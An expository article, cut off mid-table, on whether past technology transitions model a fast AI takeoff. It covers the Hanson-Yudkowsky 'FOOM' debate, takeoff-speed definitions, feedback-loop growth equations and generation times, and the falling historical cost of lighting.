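# Past technology transitions as a model for fast AI takeoff: the "slow-motion FOOM" analogy and what it assumes

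## What a FOOM is, and the claim that history was a slow one

According to the "slow-motion FOOM" analogy, technological growth over the last few centuries was already a runaway process of self-improvement, but slow enough for people to live through, and a fast takeoff of artificial intelligence (AI) would be the same process at a higher speed. Other writers use the same history to argue that AI will take decades to change the economies that adopt it, as steam and electricity did.

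Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A FOOM is a very fast takeoff caused by recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which in turn contribute more. In the 2008 debate over the idea, the word meant a takeoff lasting weeks or hours. RSI is a feedback loop, a process whose output later becomes an input to the same process. Compound interest is a familiar example of such a loop.

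In economic history, diffusion is the spread of an existing technology among its possible users, which can take far longer than the invention did. A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that users improve through their own inventions.

### From Good's machine to the debate of 2008

The idea of a runaway loop in machine intelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine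 would be the last invention people needed to make.

The argument doesn't establish whether the second machine would follow the first by an afternoon or by ten years, or whether it would be twice as capable or barely better. Most of the later dispute is about how long each improvement takes and how large it is.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea in a long series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly make technical advances that would take humans decades. By "local" he meant that the jump would happen in one place while the rest of the world stayed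 roughly where it was. Hanson objected to "local", although Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to "fast".

Hanson began with the observation that people use ordinary tools to improve other tools. Sometimes these improvements form a circle, in which tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the circle is short and its links are strong, the whole set improves quickly for a while. These bursts of mutual improvement usually fade, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that planned to take a set of tools through such a burst in private until it could suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

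The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose 1962 paper proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

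Yudkowsky argued that human brains took over the world and Engelbart's laboratory did not partly because of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for the next round. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term. The Engelbart case is good evidence that a small group with better tools does not easily outpace the rest of the economy. It is weaker evidence about a system that does the research itself, because people did all the thinking in Engelbart's laboratory, at human speed.

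### How fast is fast

"Fast" and "slow" have no agreed meaning in this literature, and the two best-known definitions measure different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The forecasting project AI Impacts describes his scale as in line with common usage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure a similar interval, but call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades.

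Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes the chapter in which he argues this. In his account, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (roughly, the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). Bostrom expected optimization power to rise during the takeoff and recalcitrance to fall. The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on these two forecasts. *Superintelligence 6* concludes that the argument does not seem to hold.

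The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by the economy instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in modern economic history. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse version of the decisive AI first, and that version would already transform the world.

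A takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's measure but not by Christiano's. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that capability may rise quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. Output statistics would hardly move in the meantime. This matters for arguments from history because the record of past technologies consists mostly of prices, output and adoption, the kind of data Christiano's measure relies on.

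By Christiano's standard, most of history counts as slow. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such jumps only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output estimates for those millennia are rough, but if the finding is right, even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard, because a milder acceleration came before the steeper one.

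### "Humanity is already self-improving"

The slow-motion analogy grew out of an objection that Yudkowsky kept hearing. In December 2008, he complained that many people denied recursive self-improvement was new and told him that humanity was already improving itself and was "already going through a FOOM".

Yudkowsky answered that inventing agriculture, and using the surplus to feed more professional inventors, differs from rewriting one's own source code. Someone could still argue that the two will behave alike, but would first have to acknowledge the difference. Yudkowsky did not expect them to, for a reason that concerns the brain. He sorted the causes of any achievement into layers. The bottom layer is whatever built the mind, which for humans is natural selection. The next layers are the mind's own workings, then knowledge about how to find things out (science is the main example), then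 ordinary knowledge such as the theory of gravity. The top layer is the actual bridge or engine.

In human history, the upper layers reinforced one another. Knowledge led to more knowledge, and discoveries such as the scientific method and professional specialisation changed how fast it grew. The lower layers barely changed. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and the brain stayed roughly constant over the last ten thousand years, so every turn of the historical loop used the same neural circuitry. Yudkowsky remarked that one has to look at a chimpanzee to see that circuitry vary.

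An AI could improve the methods it uses to think. Suppose its task is to find a better way of storing and retrieving memories, something it also does itself. If it succeeds, it can install the new method and be a better thinker when it works on the next problem. Yudkowsky wrote, "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not." He thought some such loops would flatline at once rather than explode. Which happens depends on how quickly the returns to each improvement diminish.

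Tim Tyler made the fullest case for the other side in an undated essay, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Tyler argued that Good's explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own workings, not an ultraintelligent machine, and that human beings and their machines together already form such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Tyler called it a fallacy to reason that the explosion has not begun because individual human intelligence is not increasing. Networks of people design today's machines with the help of other machines, and both the networks and the machines keep improving.

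Tyler concluded from this that machines would take over design one task at a time, and that people would gradually leave the process, reviewing code less and less often. Progress would probably not speed up suddenly when the last human left, because machines would already be writing most of the code. So an early version of "history is already a FOOM" was an argument against expecting a sudden break. It becomes a warning only if we also assume that the process is about to run much faster.

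Hanson commented that one can describe any new thing either as wholly new or as another example of something familiar, and that the question is which abstractions are most useful. Yudkowsky thought this was too lenient toward the critics. He argued that if an abstraction is too coarse to include the new feedback loop, the old trend will appear to continue. He compared relying on such an abstraction to extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

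Tyler is right that the system that designs machines has improved, and Yudkowsky is right that one of its essential parts, human thought, has not. They disagree about whether human thought limited how fast the system improved. If it did, replacing it could speed up the whole loop by a large factor, but the gain would be much smaller if the bottleneck was materials, experiments or markets.

The loop that exists in 2026 fits neither picture exactly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI as increasingly helping with AI research and development, which is closer to Tyler's mixed system of people and machines than to a program rewriting itself in memory. But this research produces a better thinker, and the new model can take over the old one's share of the work. No steam engine or printing press took over part of the work of designing the next one. Yudkowsky's distinction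 still holds in this form, but it doesn't imply that a takeoff would take only hours or weeks.

### The argument in five premises

"Slow-motion FOOM" is best understood as a label for several related arguments, since writers reason from this history in different ways. Between them, these arguments rely on five premises.

1. **Past technologies compounded through feedback.** Better tools helped people to make better tools, so that progress fed further progress.
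2. **AI's loop is of the same kind.** AI that helps to design AI is a further case of what tools, machines and science did before.
3. **The loop has to pass through diffusion in the wider economy.** AI cannot improve very far until firms and households have adopted it, adapted it and paid for the next round.
4. **Institutions adapt in step with change.** Firms, laws, regulators and professions adjust about as fast as the technology alters what they deal with.
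5. **Only the speed differs.** A fast takeoff would bring changes of the kind that history brought, in less time.

The best-known advocate of the first premise is the futurist Ray Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts his claim that a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress, makes a radical transformation of human life inevitable and near. The claim leaves open what exactly is growing exponentially. In a postscript to his December post, Yudkowsky withdrew part of what he had written about knowledge growing exponentially, an idea he said he had borrowed from Kurzweil. Physical resources do grow that way, because people reinvest them, but he found it much less clear that humanity has learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history. A falling price or rising output also shows only that a technology improved. The first premise requires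 evidence that the improvement helped cause the next one.

Tyler and Yudkowsky were arguing about the second premise. The third has its best early support in Hanson's account of Engelbart, who lacked a crowd of outside builders and users. It fails if a laboratory can replace that crowd internally, for instance with very many AI workers. The fifth premise, that only the speed differs, is stronger than it seems, because it requires the AI loop to run faster but otherwise behave as the older loops did, with the same sort of returns and obstacles. A process speeds up when each pass around its loop takes less time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this "generation time" as pivotal to any intelligence explosion.

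### Two uses of the same history

Nobody has to accept all five premises, and the two main uses of the history need different ones.

The reassuring use of the analogy, to argue that the world will slow AI down as it slowed steam, depends on the third and fourth premises. Sarma and colleagues call people who reason this way "economic skeptics" and note that their doubts are mostly not about the machines. Such a skeptic can expect very capable AI soon and still expect the economy to change slowly, because factories, robots, permits and retraining all take time, and because workers and voters may resist. Their precedent is general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to show up in measured productivity. Believers in rapid diffusion reply that no earlier technology could help with its own installation, while a sufficiently capable AI might learn a firm's customs, adapt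 to them and remove the obstacles to its own use.

The alarming use of the analogy needs the first, second and fifth premises. If the past was a self-feeding process, and AI continues it at a much higher speed, then upheavals that earlier generations met one at a time will arrive together. If the last five hundred years were squeezed into five, a century of change would pass every year, and a three-year court case would span three centuries of change. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts challenges that the world must handle "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for", with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

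Lag has opposite implications in the two arguments. A regulator might need five years to write rules for a new kind of medical software. If developers must sell that software to pay for the next version, the lag slows the technology itself. If a laboratory can build the next version without those sales, the lag delays only the rules, and the technology keeps improving for five years without them. Which case applies depends on the third premise, whether the loop has to pass through the wider economy.

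The fourth premise depends on the same point. The reassuring use claims both that institutions are slow and that they keep up. These claims are consistent as long as a technology can advance only as fast as courts, firms and regulators allow, because it will then never get far ahead of them. Once the technology can advance whether or not they allow it, evidence that institutions adapt slowly supports the alarming use instead.

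## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

The slow-motion analogy starts from the observation that technologies contribute to their own improvement. Nearly every technology does this to some degree, so the observation is little help in predicting whether a feedback loop will accelerate or fade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives computer chips as an example: better chips run better chip-design software, which engineers use to design the next chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that if recursive self-improvement just means a technology contributing to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost anything people have invented.

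Self-sustaining acceleration is growth whose rate keeps rising even when outside inputs, such as human labour, stay fixed. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee it. The chip industry has had a feedback loop for decades, but it has also hired far more researchers, so its rapid progress does not show that the loop could have kept going without them. Whether a loop accelerates or fades depends mainly on its strength, and how explosive it can become depends on its generation time, which is the time it takes to go around once.

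### One equation and three kinds of growth

Economists often describe a feedback loop with the equation

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the amount of computation a dollar buys, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent r is the loop strength, the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by one per cent.

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 5 per cent a year, so k is 0.05. The table gives the level of A for three loop strengths.

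| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r = 1, the growth rate stays at 5 per cent and the technology grows exponentially. With r = 0.5, the technology still helps to improve itself and each year's gain is larger than the last, but the gains shrink relative to A, so the growth rate falls to 2.5 per cent by year 40. With r = 1.5, the growth rate reaches 10 per cent in year 20 and 20 per cent in year 30, and the curve becomes vertical in year 40.

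Noisy data from the first ten years would not be enough to tell the three curves apart, although one leads to a fourfold improvement and another to infinity.

The constants k and r also make the analogy's fifth premise, that only the speed differs, more precise. Doubling k makes everything happen twice as fast. The r = 1.5 curve becomes vertical in year 20 instead of year 40, while the r = 0.5 curve reaches 4 in year 20 and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If AI were history sped up, it would have a larger k and the same r, whereas a different r would make it a different kind of process.

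An equation in which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time can still be useful if it fits well over a large range before growth levels off. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen to a real quantity. Exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, and the same could be true of faster-than-exponential growth.

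The measured strength also depends on the units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. The same progress therefore has a loop strength of 0 when measured in Elo and 1 when measured in odds. This is a smaller problem for technologies with a natural unit, such as the cost of a given amount of light, than for intelligence, which has none.

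### Why progress has needed more and more researchers

The simple equation leaves out the people who do the research. The economist Charles Jones put them in. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was responding to models in which more research effort produces faster growth, a prediction that did not fit the record of industrial countries. In his model,

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The other two symbols stand for two drags on progress. The first is duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of discovery by only about 41 per cent, because they get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. The second drag is that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. A larger β means that this happens faster.

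With a fixed number of researchers, the loop strength is 1 − β. Any positive β puts it below 1, so growth fades. Steady growth requires a growing research workforce, which is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern across industries, products and firms. They found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the original workforce would now need about 36 years for each doubling.

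Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that loop strength is "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For chips, a rough calculation puts it only modestly below 1. A doubling every two years is growth of about 35 per cent a year, and an 18-fold increase in researchers over some 45 years is about 6.5 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the growth of research effort by the growth of the technology, which here gives about 0.2, and therefore a loop strength of about 0.8. The 36-year doubling shows how much that shortfall adds up to over a long period.

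The main recent challenge to this evidence comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which points out that Bloom and colleagues infer β from the gap between research effort and growth rather than observing it, so they can always fit the data by choosing a different β for each period or sector. The inference also assumes that more ideas translate directly into more growth, and does not allow for changes in regulation or market structure.

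Fort and colleagues matched patents to nearly half a century of census records on American firms. Patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, even when they counted only breakthrough patents. Within firms, a one per cent increase in research spending was associated with a 0.26 per cent increase in patents at the start of the period and a 0.48 per cent increase at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken, but the part of productivity growth that patents do not explain declined.

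This weakens the case that a shortage of ideas explains slow growth in the economy as a whole. But patents cover only some ideas, as the authors acknowledge, and the challenge is weaker for Moore's law, which measures progress by a physical property of chips rather than by economic output. Their figures also don't suggest a loop strength above 1. Even at the later rate, a firm that doubled its research spending would get only about 40 per cent more patents.

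### When the technology does the research

In Jones's equation, L counts people. A better steam engine increases the number of engineers only indirectly, by making society richer or more populous, whereas an AI that can do research adds to L directly. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) lists AI that augments or replaces researchers among the forces that could offset a future slowdown.

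The simplest way to model this is to assume that AI does all the research. Let C be the amount of computing power available and let A now be the efficiency with which AI uses it. The amount of research labour is then L = C·A, since an AI that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same machines. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With AI researchers, the loop strength rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. It now exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of additional researchers outweighs the drag from ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the strength is 0.7 with a fixed human workforce and 1.2 with AI researchers, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

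Historical data can be used as a rough test of whether λ is larger than β. Under steady growth, the ratio of λ to β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, a relationship Cunningham and colleagues also use. For chips, the figures above give a ratio of about five. So although the number of chip researchers had to rise 18-fold, the industry would have accelerated strongly if better chips had supplied all the research labour. Falling research productivity in the past is therefore weak evidence that an AI loop would fade, because the number of researchers did not grow in step with the technology.

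However, the calculation overlooks that chip research also needs factories, materials and experiments, which do not increase in proportion as chips improve. The assumption that more efficient AI is equivalent to more researchers is also doubtful, because more copies of a system do not help with a task that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if the assumption were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, from efficiency, which determines how much work it does on those tasks.

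Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, thought the error might go the other way. He argued in an afterthought that two experts in one head are better than two in one room, because people communicate mostly through speech, which is slow, while all the parts of a large machine could have rapid access to one another. The machine's scientific output might therefore grow faster than its computing power. That would put Jones's λ above 1, which his model rules out for human researchers. Neither argument comes with a measurement, so the value of λ for AI researchers remains a guess.

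### Adding up several loops

Real technologies improve through many loops at once, and most loops have several links. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links along each path, then add the strengths of the separate paths. With a single improving technology, acceleration can sustain itself only if the total is above 1.

Suppose that a one per cent improvement in training methods makes an AI model 0.8 per cent more capable, and that a one per cent more capable model speeds up the search for better methods by 0.5 per cent. This feedback path has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Suppose also that knowing better methods makes it easier to find others, with a strength of 0.5. The total is 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so progress fades when outside inputs stay fixed. If models gradually become better researchers and the 0.5 in the first path rises to 0.7, that path's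 strength becomes 0.56 and the total 1.06, so progress accelerates. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the AI loop below the threshold in 2026, but getting stronger.

Because the strengths of the links multiply, one very weak link makes a path nearly useless, however strong the others are. Engelbart's laboratory is a plausible example, since better tools there did little to speed up the building of further tools.

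Because the paths add, technologies that would fade on their own can accelerate together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proves a version of this for AI laboratories that learn from one another. For example, an improvement in either of two industries might return 0.5 times its size through that industry's internal loop and 0.6 times its size through the other industry's products. Neither industry reaches 1 internally, but an improvement in both returns 1.1 times its size, so the pair accelerates. This is a numerical example of Hanson's circle of tools. A historian who examined industries one at a time could therefore miss an acceleration.

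*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological feedback loops with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A technology whose technical loop is too weak to accelerate on its own could therefore still accelerate because its sales fund further research.

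The strength of a feedback loop can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that end when the remaining parts limit overall progress. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Burtsev describes the same limit with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later rounds, and below 1 their effects die out. As a field approaches the limit of what its current methods can achieve, the number falls toward zero, so a period of real self-amplification can end. This fits Hanson's observation that bursts of mutual improvement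 among tools usually fade.

Burtsev's model also separates speed from self-amplification. More money or more researchers can produce rapid progress in a system whose reproduction number is below 1. A system that has just passed 1 may amplify its improvements too slowly for anyone to notice. A steep fall in prices is therefore poor evidence for either side of the argument about history.

### Why generation time matters

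The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped to produce the next, but real feedback takes time. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross that distance, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. We hear a continuous howl because the steps are so short. In AI development, one step can take months or years.

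In the earlier example, the loop with r = 1.5 reached infinity in year 40. If its improvements take effect only once a year, A is about 130 after 40 years and about 5,000 five years later. A still grows very quickly, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

Ord proves that this holds however large the improvements are, as long as the generation time has a minimum. For growth to reach infinity in finite time, the level of the technology must be able to rise without limit, and the generation times must shrink toward zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, shrink quickly enough because their sum never exceeds one year, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit.

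Whether a loop reaches infinity in finite time depends on how fast its generation times shrink and, surprisingly, hardly at all on the size of each improvement. A loop can reach infinity by adding the same fixed amount each round if the times shrink fast enough, but if they shrink slightly too slowly, it won't do so even if each round multiplies the technology by an astronomical number. Ord concludes that a strong loop normally grows faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time, an outcome that looked like a rare special case in the continuous equations.

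Generation time also limits loops whose growth is far from infinite. If the reproduction number in Burtsev's model is 2 and a development cycle takes a year, the effect of an improvement can at most double each year, however much money and labour researchers add. To go faster, they have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The standard example of a shrinking generation time comes from Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning. In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the work of keeping Moore's law going. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings and computing speed is infinite.

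Solomonoff's own version was more gradual and included a budget. He assumed that a community of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers was halving the cost of computing every four years. Once machines equivalent to the whole community joined it, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial researchers, who would make computing cheaper still. With enough annual spending to buy machines equivalent to one such community at the starting price, the equations reached infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 multiplied the time by less than five because most of the growth soon came from the feedback loop.

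Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers had moved to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and nobody could know that more would follow. But he still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within 11 years. He compared the effect to people encountering relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year, an early form of the idea that a fast takeoff would compress history.

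Ord adds that the example leaves out both of Jones's drags and the growing amount of capital that each generation of chips has needed. It also assumes that a new generation can arrive in a week, and later in a second, if its designers think fast enough, even though someone still has to build the machines that make the chips.

Each kind of AI improvement has its own generation time. By Ord's estimate, replacing today's most advanced method of printing circuits on chips would take decades. Designing a better way to pretrain a model, the long first stage of its training, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can take seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI a good researcher. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably soon run out of useful changes, because the model stays the same. AI might shorten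 all these times considerably, but Ord expects each to reach a minimum.

Growth can still be very fast when doubling times have a minimum. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than half a year. The first three doublings take three and a half years, and every later one takes half a year. Computer speed no longer becomes infinite in year four, but after ten years computers are about 65,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times at the original rate of one doubling every two years.

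Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could follow a similar course. Progress would start at its human pace, speed up as AI took over more of the research, continue at a much higher but steady rate, and then level off. Even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year. The argument from generation times therefore rules out the most extreme form of FOOM but doesn't make a dangerously fast takeoff much less likely.

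### What to look for in the historical record

The strength of a technology's feedback loop depends on how quickly research effort grew as well as how quickly the technology improved. If a technology improved by 3 per cent a year while the effort to improve it grew by 5 per cent, its loop would have faded even if the technology had done all its own research. If it improved by 5 per cent a year while effort grew by 3 per cent, the loop faded only because people, rather than the technology itself, did the research.

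Price records give doubling times, which combine the length of each round (the generation time) with the size of its improvement. A loop that doubles its output every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, so price records cannot reveal the generation time. To find it for steam power, one would have to ask how long a better engine took to help somebody build the next one.

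In the past, a technology could add researchers mainly by supporting a larger, richer or better educated population, and it takes at least two decades to raise and train a researcher. That time has not been shrinking. Fort and colleagues cite a 2009 finding that researchers make their first invention at a later age as knowledge grows.

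## Lighting: two centuries of falling cost

Price records for artificial light go back seven centuries, and the service has hardly changed, since a candle and a modern bulb both produce visible light. Light output is measured in lumens. A candle gives off about 12 lumens and a traditional 100-watt bulb about 1,600. A lumen-hour is the light that a one-lumen source gives off in an hour, so a candle needs about 83 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours, and the bulb needs about 38 minutes.

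### From animal fat to semiconductors

In the early 1700s, candles provided at least 90 per cent of British lighting, according to Our World in Data's *From candles to electrons*. Most were tallow candles, made from livestock fat. Their first rivals were whale oil for lamps and candles made from spermaceti, a waxy substance from sperm whales. Spermaceti candles burned brighter than tallow and did not soften in hot weather, but they were expensive. George Washington calculated that burning one for five hours a night would cost £8 a year, well over $1,000 in today's money, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

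Town gas, which was piped to burners, replaced candles. Gasworks made it by heating coal, so the new fuel came from the coal industry. In the early 1800s, a unit of energy from gas cost more than one from tallow but gave about twice as much light, as Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* explains. By 1850, gas provided 78 per cent of British lighting. Kerosene, a liquid lamp fuel, was first made from coal tar, which Big Think describes as a by-product of making gas. The young oil industry later made it from crude petroleum, and by 1900 the price of oil had fallen sixfold.

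Electric lamps replaced the flame with a thin filament that glows when a current heats it. A hotter filament turns more of its energy into visible light, so lamp makers looked for materials that could survive higher temperatures. They moved from carbonised bamboo and cellulose to tantalum, which Edison Tech Center's *History of the Incandescent Light* identifies as the first metal filament on the market, and then to tungsten. Lamp efficiency rose fivefold between 1879 and 1913. The generators and wires came from electrical engineering, and the better filaments from metallurgy. Electricity at first cost five times as much as gas, but electric lighting was ten times as efficient, so the light was cheaper.

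In a fluorescent lamp, a current passes through mercury vapour and produces ultraviolet light, which a chemical coating called a phosphor turns into visible light. A light-emitting diode (LED) produces light directly from a semiconductor crystal. For decades LEDs served mainly as red indicator lights. In 1992, Shuji Nakamura's team made the blue LED needed for white lamps, which use a phosphor, as fluorescent lamps do, to convert part of the blue light into other colours. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *Targeted funding of innovation for the energy transition* reports that LED makers also adopted indium tin oxide, a transparent material that conducts electricity and had long been used to keep ice off aircraft cockpit windows.

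The table gives the efficiency of each kind of lamp. The figures up to 1992 are estimates by the economist William Nordhaus, which the website Human Progress reproduces. The LED figure comes from the International Energy Agency's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026).

| Light source | Lumens per watt | Main outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 | Whaling |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 | Whaling |
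| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 | Coal |
| Filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | Electricity |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 14 | Electricity, metallurgy |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68 | Electricity, chemistry |
| Average new LED, 2026 | about 100 | Electricity, semiconductors |

Our World in Data's *Light at Night* attributes more of the gain to switching between sources than to improving each one, but the split depends on when the sources are compared. Gas was only about twice as efficient as candles when it arrived, and its efficiency then rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1950. If lighting contributed to its own progress, it most likely did so during these long periods of improvement after a new source arrived.

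### The price of light in hours of work

*Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) uses lighting to test whether ordinary price indexes miss the benefits of new products. An index that tracks the price of candles and then the price of bulbs is a poor measure of the price of light. Nordhaus combined the efficiency of each period's lamps with the price of their fuel to find the cost of 1,000 lumen-hours. Dividing that cost by the hourly wage gives the time a worker had to work to buy that much light.

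In 1800 it took about 5.4 hours of work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light. By 1900 it took 0.22 hours, and by 1992 it took 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second. This 45,000-fold fall equals about 15.5 halvings in 192 years, or one about every 12 years. The halving time was about 22 years in the nineteenth century and 8.5 years in the twentieth.

Some of that apparent speed-up comes from the choice of lamp. The 1992 figure assumes a compact fluorescent lamp, which was almost five times as efficient as a filament bulb. With a filament bulb, the total fall would be roughly 9,000-fold, and the halving time since 1800 would be nearly 15 years.

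The 45,000-fold figure combines better lamps with energy that became cheaper relative to wages. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *The continuous technological revolution* describes compact fluorescent bulbs as about 45,000 times more efficient than the lights of 200 years earlier, but by Nordhaus's own estimates they were about 680 times as efficient as a spermaceti candle. The remaining factor of about 66 came from energy prices and wages. Better lamps therefore account for a little over nine of the 15.5 halvings, and cheaper energy and higher wages for the other six. Nordhaus also gives a factor of 900 to 1,600, which is the amount by which traditional indexes overstated the growth in the price of light.

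Even if advances in lighting did lead to further advances in lighting, that feedback would mostly have to show up in those nine halvings, since wages rose because the whole economy became more productive.

LEDs have continued to lower the cost of light. Human Progress calculates that an American worker on the average wage in 2025 could earn 1,000 lumen-hours in 0.0735 seconds, using an LED that produces 228 lumens per watt. That is just over a sixth of the time needed in 1992, which means the time has halved about every 13 years. The calculation uses one of the best LEDs available, and with an average new LED the time would be about 0.17 seconds. It also leaves out the price of the lamp, but this matters less because electricity makes up most of the cost of lighting a room.

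### The British record by half-century

Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, built a similar series for Britain. They averaged across the mix of lamps people used, so a new lamp affects the price only as households and firms adopt it. The table gives their estimates in year-2000 pounds and the halving time calculated from them.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (£) | Lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour | Halving time of the price over the previous 50 years |
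|---|---|---|---|
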